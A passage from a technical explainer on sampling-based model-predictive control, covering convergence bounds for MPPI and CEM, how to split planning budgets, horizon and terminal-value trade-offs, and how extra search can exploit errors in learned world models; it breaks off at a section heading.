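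Besides linear dynamics and quadratic cost, the result requires the planner to keep σ and τ fixed, draw fresh independent samples in each iteration, and keep its mean within a set distance R·σ of the best plan. It also requires the r directions that the analysis tracks to include every direction that affects the cost. The probability that the mean stays within that distance but the bound fails is then at most ζ.

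N must also exceed a minimum that depends strongly on where the search starts. For two action components, six iterations, ζ = 0.05 and a noise level that gives q = 0.5 in the ideal geometry, the minimum is about 540 samples if the mean stays within one standard deviation of the best plan, and about 1.6 million if it may lie three standard deviations away. Real planners use far fewer samples, and the proof leaves a constant inside 𝒜 unspecified, so the bound describes the shape of the trade-off but cannot predict a robot's performance.

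### Splitting a fixed budget

As an invented example, suppose q = 0.5, b = 1, and the square root of the cost gap starts at 10. The bound is 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6 after one iteration, 3.0 after three, and 2.1 after six, and it never falls below 2. Quadrupling N halves b, which lowers this floor to 1.

Suppose the planner can run 600 rollouts per decision and b = 1 when N = 100, so that b = 10/√N. The table gives the bound on √Δ for different ways of using the 600 rollouts, ignoring the slow logarithmic growth of b with I.

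| Iterations (I) | Samples (N) | b | Remaining initial error | Accumulated batch error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.41 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.58 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.71 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.91 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 50 | 1.41 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 20 | 2.24 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Splitting the samples into about five iterations of 120 works best, though four or six iterations do almost as well. A single large batch wastes samples on estimating the slope very precisely at a poor starting point, while thirty tiny batches reach the right region quickly but then jitter around it.

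With ten times the budget, the best number of iterations rises only from five to seven, while the number of samples rises from 120 to about 860. Most of any extra compute should go to samples because the initial error shrinks exponentially with I, while the floor shrinks only as 1/√N. Fu and Ning's sufficient conditions for reaching a target cost gap also favour samples. With q = 0.5, halving the target adds half an iteration and doubles the number of samples. The calculation leaves out planning time, which favours samples further because only they can run in parallel.

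The planner also needs many iterations when the cost is much flatter in some directions than in others, because λ is then small and q is close to 1. Control-geometry straightening aims to even out the curvature. In Fu and Ning's Push-T test with 128 samples, both CEM and MPPI reached high success rates in fewer iterations on a model trained with it.

The theory for CEM is narrower. Fu and Ning show that each iteration multiplies the error by a factor that depends only on the elite share and r. This holds close to the best plan, with unlimited samples and a fixed search width, provided the cost has equal curvature in the directions that affect it. When the elites are the best quarter, their formula gives a factor of about 0.14 for two action components and 0.50 for ten. They do not claim that CEM converges when the width changes at every iteration, as it does in planners.

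### Convergence results for MPPI

Yi, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *CoVO-MPC*, proved that MPPI converges at least linearly on quadratic problems, so each iteration shrinks the error by at least a constant factor, like q above. They extended their analysis from linear systems whose dynamics change over time to more general nonlinear systems. The rate depends on the temperature and on the covariance of the sampling noise, so they designed a controller that chooses the covariance to make convergence as fast as possible. It outperformed standard MPPI by 43% to 54% in quadrotor tasks, in simulation and on real hardware.

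The covariance matters because the actions in a plan have unequal effects. *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that, in a linear system that amplifies disturbances, the curvature of the cost with respect to the first action grows exponentially with the horizon. Noise wide enough to explore the last action is then far too wide for the first. The paper's method builds feedback into the sampling and recovers Yi and colleagues' optimal covariance in a limiting case.

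Yi and colleagues' convergence result assumes unlimited samples. Two analyses from 2026 drop that assumption and also allow costs with several local minima. Fiedler and Borghi assume a single best plan that is clearly better than distant alternatives. If the search starts within distance d of that plan and must get within distance ε, it needs log₂(2d/ε) iterations, rounded up. For example, a search that starts within 10 units and has a tolerance of 0.1 needs eight iterations. The result also requires a low enough temperature, and the number of samples per iteration must grow in proportion to the number of iterations and exponentially with the number of free values in the plan. They do not claim that the constants are easy to find for a real system.

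They also explain why the original MPPI controller could work with only one iteration per decision. At a low enough temperature, a single iteration with unlimited samples lands near the best plan, and further iterations improve the accuracy. With finitely many samples, however, lowering the temperature reduces the effective sample size, so the planner needs more samples.

Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, measured the error from finite sampling on a simulated four-joint arm moving through a narrow passage, with 20 free values per plan. With 5,000 samples, lowering the temperature generally increased this error, although it brought the unlimited-sample answer closer to the best plan. At a fixed temperature, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, tested from 500 to 50,000. Across that range, it was smaller when the search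 started from a good plan than when it started from zeros.

Convergence within one plan does not guarantee that the machine behaves well over many decisions. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a survey, listed the stability of MPPI-type controllers as an open problem. Lei and colleagues have since proved a weaker property called practical recurrence. This means that if the horizon is long enough, the temperature low enough and N large enough, the system reaches a small region around its target from any bounded set of starting states, within a finite time and with high probability.

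### When the search narrows too early

More iterations help only if the search has not already converged. Fiedler and Borghi illustrate this with a cost function that has a deep valley at 0 and a shallower one at 3. They started MPPI at 4 and used exact averages, equivalent to unlimited samples. With a noise level of 0.35, the search settled near 3 at all three temperatures they tried. With a noise level of 1, it moved toward the deep valley at every temperature. More samples would not have helped the low-noise search, and neither would more iterations, because it had already converged.

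CEM can cause the same problem on its own, because it recomputes its width from the elites in each iteration. Take the case where a plan is a single number, the score keeps rising as that number grows, and the planner keeps the best 10% of its candidates, as PlaNet and LeWorldModel do. The first iteration moves the mean by 1.75 standard deviations. The elites are close together, so the new width is only 41% of the old one. The second iteration therefore moves the mean by 0.72 of the original standard deviation, the third by 0.30, and the total never exceeds 2.98. CEM stops where a larger number would still score better, even though every iteration has improved the score. When a plan contains many numbers, each one affects the ranking less, so its width shrinks more slowly.

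The MPPI bound has the same trade-off. If σ²λ/τ = 1, then q = 0.5. Halving the noise σ raises q to 0.8, and halving it again raises q to 0.94, so the planner barely moves in each iteration. *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) shows that as the noise shrinks to zero, MPPI returns its starting plan, whatever that plan is.

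In Push-T, the pusher must reach the correct side of the block before any push helps. *Model Tensor Planning* (2025) randomised the block's starting pose and gave the planners no cost term to guide them towards contact. CEM struggled to push the block in most of the ten random seeds, which the paper attributes to a lack of exploration. The paper's method, which samples more varied action sequences, found the right contact point every time.

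Engineers disagree about how far to adapt the width. In *STORM* (2021), a controller for robot arms, updating the covariance gave better performance with fewer samples than the usual fixed covariance, and the arm was stable once it reached its goal. In the ablations in *Inferring Smooth Control* (2022), the right choice depended on the update rule. MPPI quickly lost variety in its samples and controlled poorly when it updated its covariance. Two planners with gentler weighting did worse with a fixed covariance, which suggests that a fixed width needs either greedier updates or more iterations per decision.

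A common remedy for covariance collapse is to set a minimum width for the sampling distribution, as Lee (2026) recommends in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. TD-MPC lowers its minimum standard deviation linearly from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 25,000 decisions of training, so it can explore widely while its model is poor and act more precisely later. Because the minimum keeps the sampling noise from vanishing, it also limits how precisely the planner can converge.

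### TD-MPC's variable-budget experiment

In 2022, Hansen and colleagues tested how a trained agent responds to more or less planning. They trained TD-MPC with its default settings of 6 iterations and a horizon of 5, then changed the planner without retraining. They separately varied the number of iterations, with the horizon fixed at 5, and the horizon, with 6 iterations. They also ran the learned policy with no planning. Each result is the mean of five runs.

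The main test was Quadruped Walk, in which a simulated four-legged robot with 12 action dimensions has to walk. More planning generally gave a higher return in both sweeps, but reducing the number of iterations from 6 to about 3 (7,680 model calls per plan) halved the planning compute with no loss of return. The learned policy alone generally did worse than planning.

They repeated the sweeps on four more tasks: Quadruped Run (12 action dimensions), Fish Swim (5), Reacher Hard (2) and Cartpole Swingup Sparse (1). On tasks with simple dynamics, such as Cartpole, performance changed relatively little with the budget. Planning tended to outperform the policy by a larger margin on tasks with many action dimensions, such as the two quadruped tasks. They concluded that the defaults balanced compute and performance well.

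The bound offers one explanation for the flat stretch between 3 and 6 iterations. Once the initial error is small, only the floor remains, and more iterations with the same N do not lower it. The experiment gives only limited evidence about planning budgets in general. The value function and policy learned from data the agent collected with 6 iterations, so the sweep does not show what would happen if training also used 3. Hansen and colleagues also kept the number of samples fixed, so they did not test whether moving compute from iterations to samples would have raised the return.

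### Warm starts

TD-MPC may also tolerate fewer iterations because of its warm starts. Each action it executes entered the plan four decisions earlier, as the last of five steps, so five successive searches have refined it. That adds up to 30 iterations at 6 per search, and 15 at 3 per search. LeWorldModel executes each plan in full, so its actions get only the iterations of a single search.

A warm start lowers the initial error √Δ₀ in the error bound but cannot remove it, because the machine never ends up exactly where the model predicted and the new last step of the plan has not yet been refined. In the invented example with 600 rollouts per decision, assume that each new decision adds 1 to the error left over from the previous one. Over many decisions, the bound then settles at 1.8 with one iteration, 1.5 with two and 2.0 with six. With one iteration, the bound is therefore much lower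 than the 5.4 from a cold start, which helps explain why predictive sampling can manage with one iteration per cycle.

The benefit of a warm start depends on the problem changing slowly between decisions. After a hard push or a sudden change of goal, the old plan may be worse than a fresh start, and a planner with one or two iterations would need several decisions to recover. A warm start can also keep the search in a poor local minimum, as with the start at 4 in Fiedler and Borghi's example. TD-MPC's wide initial spread guards against this, but the planner then has to use some of its iterations to narrow the search again.

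## The planning horizon and the terminal value function

Adding samples or iterations makes a planner search the same set of plans more thoroughly, while changing the horizon H changes which plans it considers and how it scores them. A longer horizon makes the planner rely less on the terminal value function, but the model's errors accumulate over more steps and the planner has more actions to optimize.

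The value function loses influence slowly as H grows. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, the simulated steps' share of the score rises from 3% at three steps to 11% at 12, and reaches 50% only at 69 steps.

*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) contains the usual worst-case calculation of how model errors accumulate. If the model's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most ε at every step, the predicted distribution over states can differ from the real one by up to nε after n steps. Over a task of H steps with rewards of at most 1, the predicted return can then be wrong by up to εH(H − 1)/2, which is 3ε for three steps, 45ε for ten and 435ε for thirty.

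Each extra step in the horizon also adds one variable per action dimension to the search. With N and I fixed, the planner then covers a smaller share of the possible plans. The N-chain is close to the worst case for this.

### A bound that combines the three errors

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, proved a bound that contains all three effects. Their method, LOOP, trains a value function with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and uses it to score the ends of short plans. Let J* be the best achievable return and J_H the return of a planner with horizon H. Then

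$$J^{*} - J_{H} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^{H}}\left[\,C(H) + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^{H}\epsilon_v\right],$$

$$C(H) \;=\; \epsilon_m\left(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^{t} \;+\; H\gamma^{H}V_{\max}\right).$$

The symbols are:

- ε_v, the largest error of the value function in any state, compared with the value of acting optimally from there.
- ε_m, the largest error of the model in one step. It is a total variation distance, meaning the biggest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to any outcome.
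- ε_p, the search error, which is the gap between the best plan's score in the model and the score of the plan that the planner found.
- R_max and V_max, the largest possible reward and the largest possible value estimate.

The value function can overestimate the value at the end of the chosen plan by ε_v and underestimate it at the end of the best plan by ε_v, so the planner can choose a plan that is worse by 2γ^H ε_v after discounting. The search error adds ε_p. The model's predicted state distribution can be wrong by tε_m after t steps, which can change the predicted return by up to tε_m γ^t R_max at step t and Hε_m γ^H V_max at the end. These errors also count twice, because they can affect both the chosen plan and the best one. The factor 1/(1 − γ^H) adds up the losses from successive plans.

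That last factor depends on the proof's simplifying assumption that the agent carries out all H actions before it plans again, and so uses the value function only once every H steps. Most controllers don't do this. For an agent that replans after every action, a bound follows from a 1994 result by Singh and Yee, which Sikchi and colleagues restate. It shows that a one-step planner with an exact model loses at most 2γε_v/(1 − γ). Planning H − 1 steps further multiplies the value error by γ^(H−1), so the loss is at most 2γ^H ε_v/(1 − γ).

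With γ = 0.99, a one-step planner can lose 198ε_v in the worst case. A three-step planner can lose 65ε_v if it executes all three steps before replanning, but 194ε_v if it replans at every step. Three steps of lookahead therefore barely reduce the worst-case loss for a controller that replans at every step. Actual losses are often smaller, because the value function may overrate neighbouring states by similar amounts, and a shared error does not change the ranking of plans.

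Total variation is also a harsh measure because, if both the model and the real system are deterministic, a prediction that misses by a millimetre has an error of 1, the same as one that misses by a metre. The bound is therefore useful mainly for showing how the errors trade off.

### An example in which seven steps are best

In an invented example, γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, V_max = 5, the value error is 0.1, the model error is 0.01 and the search is perfect.

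| Horizon (H) | Loss from value error | Loss from model error | Bound on total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.08 | 1.37 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.26 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 1.52 | 1.55 |

The bound is lowest at seven steps and stays within about 2% of that from five steps to ten. It rises to 1.80 for an unlimited horizon, which is still below its value for a one-step plan. Halving the model error lengthens the best horizon to ten steps, while halving the value error instead shortens it to five. The best horizon also shortens, to four steps, if the search error ε_p grows by 0.1 for every step in the plan.

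An intermediate horizon is best only if the value estimates have a smaller range than R_max/(1 − γ), the largest value that any state could have, or if the search gets worse as plans get longer. If V_max equals R_max/(1 − γ), the loss from model error is the same at every horizon, because a wrongly predicted state causes the same loss whether it is scored by the value function or by simulated rewards. With fixed errors and a perfect search, the bound then only falls as H grows. In the example, this would happen if V_max were 10 instead of 5.

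### Why a less accurate model calls for a shorter horizon

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues analysed the same trade-off earlier, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They shortened the horizon by giving the agent a lower discount factor for planning than the one they used to evaluate its behaviour. A planner with discount factor γ gives little weight to rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away. This number, its *effective planning horizon*, is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

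A theorem restated in *POMRL* (2022) bounds the loss by two terms. The first comes from undervaluing late rewards and disappears when the planning discount equals the evaluation discount. The second comes from planning in a model estimated from limited data and vanishes as the data increase. The agent should therefore plan with the evaluation discount when data are plentiful, but when data are scarce, a lower planning discount can give a better result even when that result is judged by the evaluation discount.

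The second term grows with the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares this to overfitting. When only the next few rewards count, few policies can be optimal, so planning with a noisy model has few chances to select a bad one. A longer horizon lets more policies be optimal, and some of them look good only because of errors in the model. Jiang and colleagues left open how quickly this number grows with the discount. The 2018 paper found that it appears to grow gradually, which makes the discount a usable control on overfitting.

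The same paper replicated Jiang and colleagues' experimental finding that, on randomly generated problems, intermediate discounts worked best and the best discount rose when the model had more trajectories to learn from. In *POMRL*, the best discount also rose with more data, and when the agent put more weight on prior knowledge of the true dynamics. These planners do not find plans by random sampling, so search error does not explain why shorter horizons worked best for them.

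A single horizon for a whole task is a compromise, because a model is usually more accurate in some states than in others. A walking robot's model may predict the swing of a leg more accurately than the moment of contact. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to the largest cumulative model error around it. The agent learns these errors by temporal-difference learning, which is also used to train value functions. The method learned policies considerably more efficiently than the model-based and model-free baselines.

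Collecting more data doesn't always allow a longer horizon. *Planning with Exploration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared four model-based methods with two model-free ones on four simulated control tasks. The model-based methods stopped improving after about 400,000 interactions, and the model-free methods later overtook them. The team calls this plateau the dynamics bottleneck, a term from the 2019 paper *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and traces it to errors in the predicted return of a rollout. These errors lead the agent to a mediocre policy, which then collects data that do little to correct the model.

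Their bound on that error grows with H and, unlike the LOOP bound, includes the reward network's mistakes. With γ = 0.99, those mistakes alone can contribute 3 times the network's largest one-step error over three steps and 26 times over thirty.

### A longer horizon can hurt even with an exact simulator

Hafner and colleagues also used the true simulator to compare settings for PlaNet's planner. On the cheetah running task, they varied the horizon and the numbers of iterations, candidates and elites, and return ranged from 132 to 837. A horizon of 6 gave poor results, about 8 was best, and much longer horizons lowered the return. More candidates, more iterations and fewer elites tended to help.

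Hafner and colleagues argue that long horizons hurt performance because they enlarge the search space. The simulator was exact, so model error cannot be the cause. PlaNet also has no terminal value function, which explains the failure at six steps. The controller repeats each action four times on this task, so a six-step plan covers 24 simulator steps, and the planner ignores any reward after that.

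A simplified calculation shows how extra steps can worsen the action the controller executes. The cheetah has six actuators, so an 8-step plan contains 48 numbers and a 50-step plan contains 300. Suppose every number has an equal and independent effect on the score. The average of the best 100 of 1,000 candidates lies 1.75 standard deviations from the starting plan, as before, but this distance is shared among all the numbers, so each one moves by 1.75/√48 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations in the short plan and 1.75/√300 ≈ 0.10 in the long one. Averaging 100 elites leaves a random error of about 0.10 in each number. After one iteration on the 50-step plan, the first action's shift toward a higher score is therefore no larger than the random error, and PlaNet executes only that action before restarting the search from scratch.

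On this account, the best horizon of 8 depends on both the task and the planning budget, and a planner with more samples should be able to use a longer one. PlaNet's near-identical cheetah scores with the learned model and the simulator both came from the default settings, with a horizon of 12. In the sweep, other settings on the simulator scored about 180 points more, so the planner was probably limiting both scores.

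### Planning three steps ahead

TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, a quarter of PlaNet's default horizon, and still controls tasks that last hundreds of decisions. It can do so because its value function, learned during training, estimates the return beyond those three steps.

Each training update moves the network's value estimate for a state towards the next reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Over many updates, information about a distant reward spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the states that lead to it. At decision time, the planner needs only to find which state within three steps has the best prospects, because the network has learned during training much of what a 100-step search would have to discover at every decision.

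*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what the value function adds. The system monitors a learned policy and plans a safe alternative when the policy proposes an unsafe action. In the example, an agent must go around an obstacle, and the left and right routes look equally good within the planning horizon. A puddle beyond the horizon on the right would reduce the reward. The learned value function accounts for the puddle, so the planner chooses the left route.

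The team proved that, given known dynamics, the loss during such recoveries falls exponentially with planning depth. They note that the compute needed for planning also rises exponentially with depth, but that a fairly small horizon is enough in practice. Across 13 benchmarks, their method achieved a 29% higher return after training than the next best safety method and triggered its safety monitor 76% less often.

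A short horizon works badly without a good value function. Sikchi and colleagues tested this with three-step plans on five simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks. Their method, LOOP, learned from much less data than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the model-free algorithm that trained its value function. A planner with the same horizon and no terminal value performed poorly. So did a version whose value function estimated the return of the behaviour in its stored data, which included the agent's poor early attempts. The planner needed an estimate of how much return the agent could get from a state by acting well.

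A somewhat longer plan can still be too short, as a test on a simulated radio-controlled car shows. The car earns reward for driving fast round a small circle, which requires it to drift. LOOP learned to drift, but planners without a value function did not, because the reward from a controlled slide comes only after their planning horizon ends.

Longer plans also did little to improve on a learned value function when the data were fixed. Sikchi and colleagues added LOOP to two algorithms that learn only from recorded data, and tuned the horizon and three other settings on 12 datasets. Of the 24 best configurations, 14 used a horizon of 2, nine used 4, and one used 10. Planning still improved performance by an average of 16% over one algorithm and 29% over the other. The configuration with a horizon of 10 was for a dataset of random walking attempts, on which the score was close to zero with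 or without planning.

A better value function can improve a short-horizon planner, but it can take a long time to train. POLO, an earlier method, runs the planner to produce the value function's training targets. Sikchi and colleagues' own implementation of POLO took about 84 hours for 100,000 steps on a running task, compared with about 7 hours for LOOP. It also performed worse than LOOP, possibly because they could not give its planner enough compute.

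### Averaging the score over several depths

A planner with a fixed horizon trusts the value function at one depth only. If the estimate there is wrong for a particular plan, nothing in the score corrects it, and more search makes the planner more likely to find such plans. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient TDMPC*, spread the risk by scoring each plan at every depth from 1 to H and taking the average:

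$$\text{score} \;=\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{t}\hat r_t + \gamma^{h}\hat V(z_h)\right).$$

The term for depth h adds the first h predicted rewards to the value function's estimate of the rewards after that. With a horizon of six, if the value estimate is 12 points too high at the last step only, an ordinary score rises by 12 points, ignoring the discount, but the average rises by only 2.

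Each of the six terms estimates a different quantity, because each assumes that the agent follows the plan for a different number of steps, h, and then switches to its learned policy. The average therefore favours plans that remain good if the agent abandons them early. It penalises a plan that succeeds only after six coordinated actions, unless the value function already assigns high values to the states partway through. The average depth in a six-step score is only 3.5 steps, so the method is closer to TD-MPC2's three-step planning than its horizon suggests.

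Evers and colleagues built this into BMPC, a successor of TD-MPC2 that trains its policy to imitate the planner. Their agent, EfficientTDMPC, plans six steps ahead instead of three when it acts, and averages each candidate plan's score over four dynamics networks instead of using one. With 512 samples and 6 iterations, the rollouts take 512 × 6 × 6 × 4 = 73,728 dynamics calls each time the agent plans, compared with 9,216 for BMPC. The number of sequential calls only doubles, from 18 to 36.

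On 42 tasks from two simulated benchmarks, EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final aggregate performance with 57% fewer interactions with the environment. The team also tested the components on five tasks, with at least five random seeds each, and measured the area under the learning curve, which rewards fast learning as well as a high final return:

- The practical changes, which include the longer horizon, faster use of new data and cheaper replanning on stored states, gave a mild improvement on their own.
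- Adding the average over depths and the four dynamics networks brought the total gain to 56% over BMPC.
- Adding only the extra dynamics networks to BMPC gave gains of 10%, 22% and 33% with two, four and eight networks.

These results are good evidence for the three changes combined, but they don't isolate the effect of the longer horizon. The planner also supplied the training data and the policy's training targets, so part of the gain may come from better learning rather than from the search at test time. Training took about as long as BMPC's, 47 minutes against 45 per 100,000 decisions, because Evers and colleagues replanned stored states with 64 samples instead of 512 and kept the horizon for that replanning at three.

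### Goals beyond the planning horizon

In planners such as LeWorldModel's, the latent distance to the goal serves as a terminal value function. It needs to be small when the goal is only a few actions away, which is not the same as being nearby in a straight line. In TwoRooms, a point just across the wall from the goal can be many steps away from it through the door.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel on TwoRooms and found that success depended heavily on the distance to the goal. The original team's released model reached 84% of goals 25 frames ahead with a budget of 50 steps, but only 14% of goals 100 frames ahead with a budget of 150. LeWorldModel's plans cover 25 frames, so only the nearer goals are within one plan. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of distance because recorded episodes last at most 101 frames, so goals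 100 frames ahead come only from episodes in which the data-collecting policy ran out of time.

Singh also compared three trained models whose one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. On the nearer goals, planning always worked better with a more accurate model. On the farther goals, with 150 steps, the least accurate model reached 80%, while the other two reached 26% and 14% and ended up farther from the goal on average than a random policy. The comparison covers one task with a single training seed per model, and the models differed in several training details. Still, it suggests that one-step error can be a poor basis for choosing a model for long-range planning.

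Jang and Ryoo (2026) showed in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* that the distance itself can limit planning success. They doubled the planning horizon to 10 model steps and put the goals twice as far away, at 50 frames. With the plain distance, LeWorldModel succeeded in 60% of TwoRooms episodes and 42% of episodes in a U-shaped maze. Changing the score but not the model or planner raised success to 96.7% on both tasks.

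Jang and Ryoo's new score measures distance only along the directions of the latent space that the system carries forward most predictably. It ignores the rest, which make up most of the space and are largely noise for planning. To find the predictable directions, they fitted a matrix that predicts each latent state from the previous one without knowing the action. Projecting onto random directions brought no comparable gain, so the choice of directions matters. Results on a second maze improved by 15 points, but those on Push-T, Reacher and Cube barely changed. Jang and Ryoo note that a better score cannot make up for a poor representation or inaccurate predictions, and that their assumptions may fail where objects collide.

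Another way to reach distant goals is to divide the search. In the N-chain with ten actions, a 20-step search has 10²⁰ possible sequences, while four 5-step searches have 400,000 in total, provided that something supplies the right intermediate states. The simplest version is PlaNet's action repeat. With each action repeated four times, a 12-step plan for the cheetah covers 48 simulator steps with 72 numbers instead of 288, but control is coarser. Hafner and colleagues suggested learning the time scale instead, possibly with a hierarchy of models. ID-WM, the two-level planner of Zhou and colleagues, is such a hierarchy, and on distant Push-T goals it did far better than a single-level planner with about the same computing time. However, the upper level can cause the lower level to fail by setting a subgoal that the machine cannot reach in the time allowed.

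## When more search lowers return

A sampling-based planner acts on the candidate plan with the highest estimated return. The estimate comes from a learned model and a learned value function, whose errors make some candidates look better than they are. Choosing the highest score favours those candidates. Each extra sample is another chance to find a plan whose return is greatly overestimated, and each extra iteration can steer the search further towards such plans. Using an imperfect checker to pick the best of many language-model answers has the same weakness.

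### A numerical example

Suppose that the candidates' true returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and that each score contains an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 10. The winner then owes half of its lead to merit and half to luck. If σ_q is the standard deviation of the true returns and σ_e that of the errors, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

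$$\text{real share} \;=\; \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Suppose instead that the model scores 99% of candidates exactly. The other 1% drive the machine into states that the training data do not cover. Their actual return is 80, but the model scores them at 150, so the planner picks one whenever its batch contains one.

| Samples (N) | Evenly spread errors: winner's score | Evenly spread errors: true return | Rare large errors: winner's score | Rare large errors: true return |
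|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 111 | 119 | 112 |
| 30 | 129 | 114 | 128 | 110 |
| 100 | 135 | 118 | 141 | 96 |
| 300 | 141 | 120 | 149 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 146 | 123 | 150 | 80 |

When the model's errors are evenly spread, more samples still improve the return, but the selected sample's score overstates it by a growing margin. When the errors are rare and large, the true return peaks at about a dozen samples and then falls while the score keeps rising, so an engineer watching only the scores would see steady improvement. The model with rare errors has the lower mean absolute error, at 0.7 points compared with 8 for the other model.

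Refinement can worsen the problem because the candidates' true returns become more alike as the search narrows, but their errors may not shrink at the same rate. If the standard deviation of the true returns (σ_q) falls to 2 while that of the errors (σ_e) stays at 10, only about 4% of the winner's estimated lead is real.

An error that is identical for every candidate does not change a ranking by total reward, but it does cause harm when the score is the distance to a goal. If every predicted state is off by the same amount, the planner stops where the model predicts the goal to be, and the machine ends up beside it. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models* (2026) tested this by adding one fixed correction for all actions to a frozen model. The planner's score rose from 48.7 to 76.7 on seen cases and from 24.7 to 48.0 on unseen ones.

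### Planners that exploit their models

Researchers saw plans exploit errors in learned simulators well before current world models. In *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017), a simulated arm had to push an object. Plans optimised on two baseline models relied on impossible events, such as the object moving untouched or the arm passing through it. All the models predicted similar rewards for their plans, but the baselines' predictions were far from the actual results.

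*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) found the same on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The optimised plan switched the valves abruptly, and the real process soon diverged from the prediction. The paper describes planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model".

*Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a bound on the model's one-step error on the planner's first candidates. This error is at most the model's error on the training data plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the planner's starting distribution and the data. The bound does not apply directly once the planner refits its distribution, so it does not limit the model's error when an iterative search moves away from actions like those in the training data.

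The strength of the optimiser also matters. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared CEM with a planner that follows the model's derivatives. On 50 unseen trajectories of a maze task, the derivative-based planner kept reducing the predicted distance to the goal without reducing the distance in the simulator. CEM showed almost no gap between the two, so a sampling-based search does not always find the model's errors. The team then retrained the model on recorded data altered slightly in whichever direction most increased its prediction error. After this, the derivative-based planner matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. Retraining on the planner's own trajectories, corrected by the simulator, did not help the planner.

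### The same search helped one agent and hurt another

Chang and colleagues tested whether search helps only when the model is accurate. Their N-chain example shows that random search can fail even with a perfect model because it finds no good plan. Their main experiments test search with learned models on standard control tasks.

They compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, an agent that does not plan. MR.Q learns to predict the next latent state and the reward, but only to obtain a useful internal representation, and it acts directly from its policy network. The two agents have similar networks and training losses, so Chang and colleagues could add search to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2. The search was TD-MPC2's version of MPPI in both cases, with its usual settings and three-step horizon. They recorded three quantities on 17 tasks:

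- *Dynamics error* is the squared difference between predicted and actual latent states over the three steps. The team changed MR.Q's encoder so that both latent spaces had the same scale.
- *Unroll error* is the difference between the value the planner computes for a plan, including the terminal value, and the true return in the simulator.
- *Change in return* is the agent's return with search minus its return without it.

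The table shows eight of the tasks, with dynamics errors in units of 10⁻⁵. The last three are from Gym, an older benchmark whose returns run into the thousands. The others are from the Control Suite, where the maximum return is 1,000.

| Task | MR.Q: dynamics error | MR.Q: unroll error | MR.Q: change in return | TD-MPC2: dynamics error | TD-MPC2: unroll error | TD-MPC2: change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
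| Cheetah Run | 3.2 | 2.3 | −174 | 4.9 | 3.4 | +40 |
| Dog Stand | 8.6 | 15.5 | −238 | 4.4 | 3.7 | −349 |
| Humanoid Stand | 5.3 | 4.0 | −757 | 3.4 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Humanoid Walk | 12.2 | 14.9 | −291 | 8.8 | 40.6 | +273 |
| Walker Run | 3.0 | 12.5 | −263 | 4.4 | 12.2 | +158 |
| Ant | 4.8 | 136.9 | +166 | 11.5 | 538.9 | −1,901 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.4 | 208.0 | −8,395 | 15.9 | 59.7 | +6,502 |
| Walker2d | 2.5 | 36.6 | −5,870 | 3.3 | 43.6 | −1,963 |

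Search lowered MR.Q's return on 16 of the 17 tasks and raised TD-MPC2's on 12. Yet MR.Q had lower dynamics error than TD-MPC2 on 13 tasks and lower unroll error on 11.

This is strong evidence that average model accuracy does not predict whether search will help, but it does not rule out model error as a cause. The team measured errors along trajectories that the trained agents followed. A planner also scores thousands of candidates that it never executes, so a model that is accurate on the executed ones can still mislead the search, as in the example with rare errors.

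The two agents also had different amounts to gain from search, because each was compared with its own policy. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* that TD-MPC2's policy network learns poorly on hard tasks such as Dog Run and Humanoid Run, and that much of the agent's performance on them comes from planning. MR.Q's policy is strong without search, averaging 0.84 of the maximum on the Control Suite, compared with 0.78 for TD-MPC2 with search.

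### Why the value function is wrong where the planner looks

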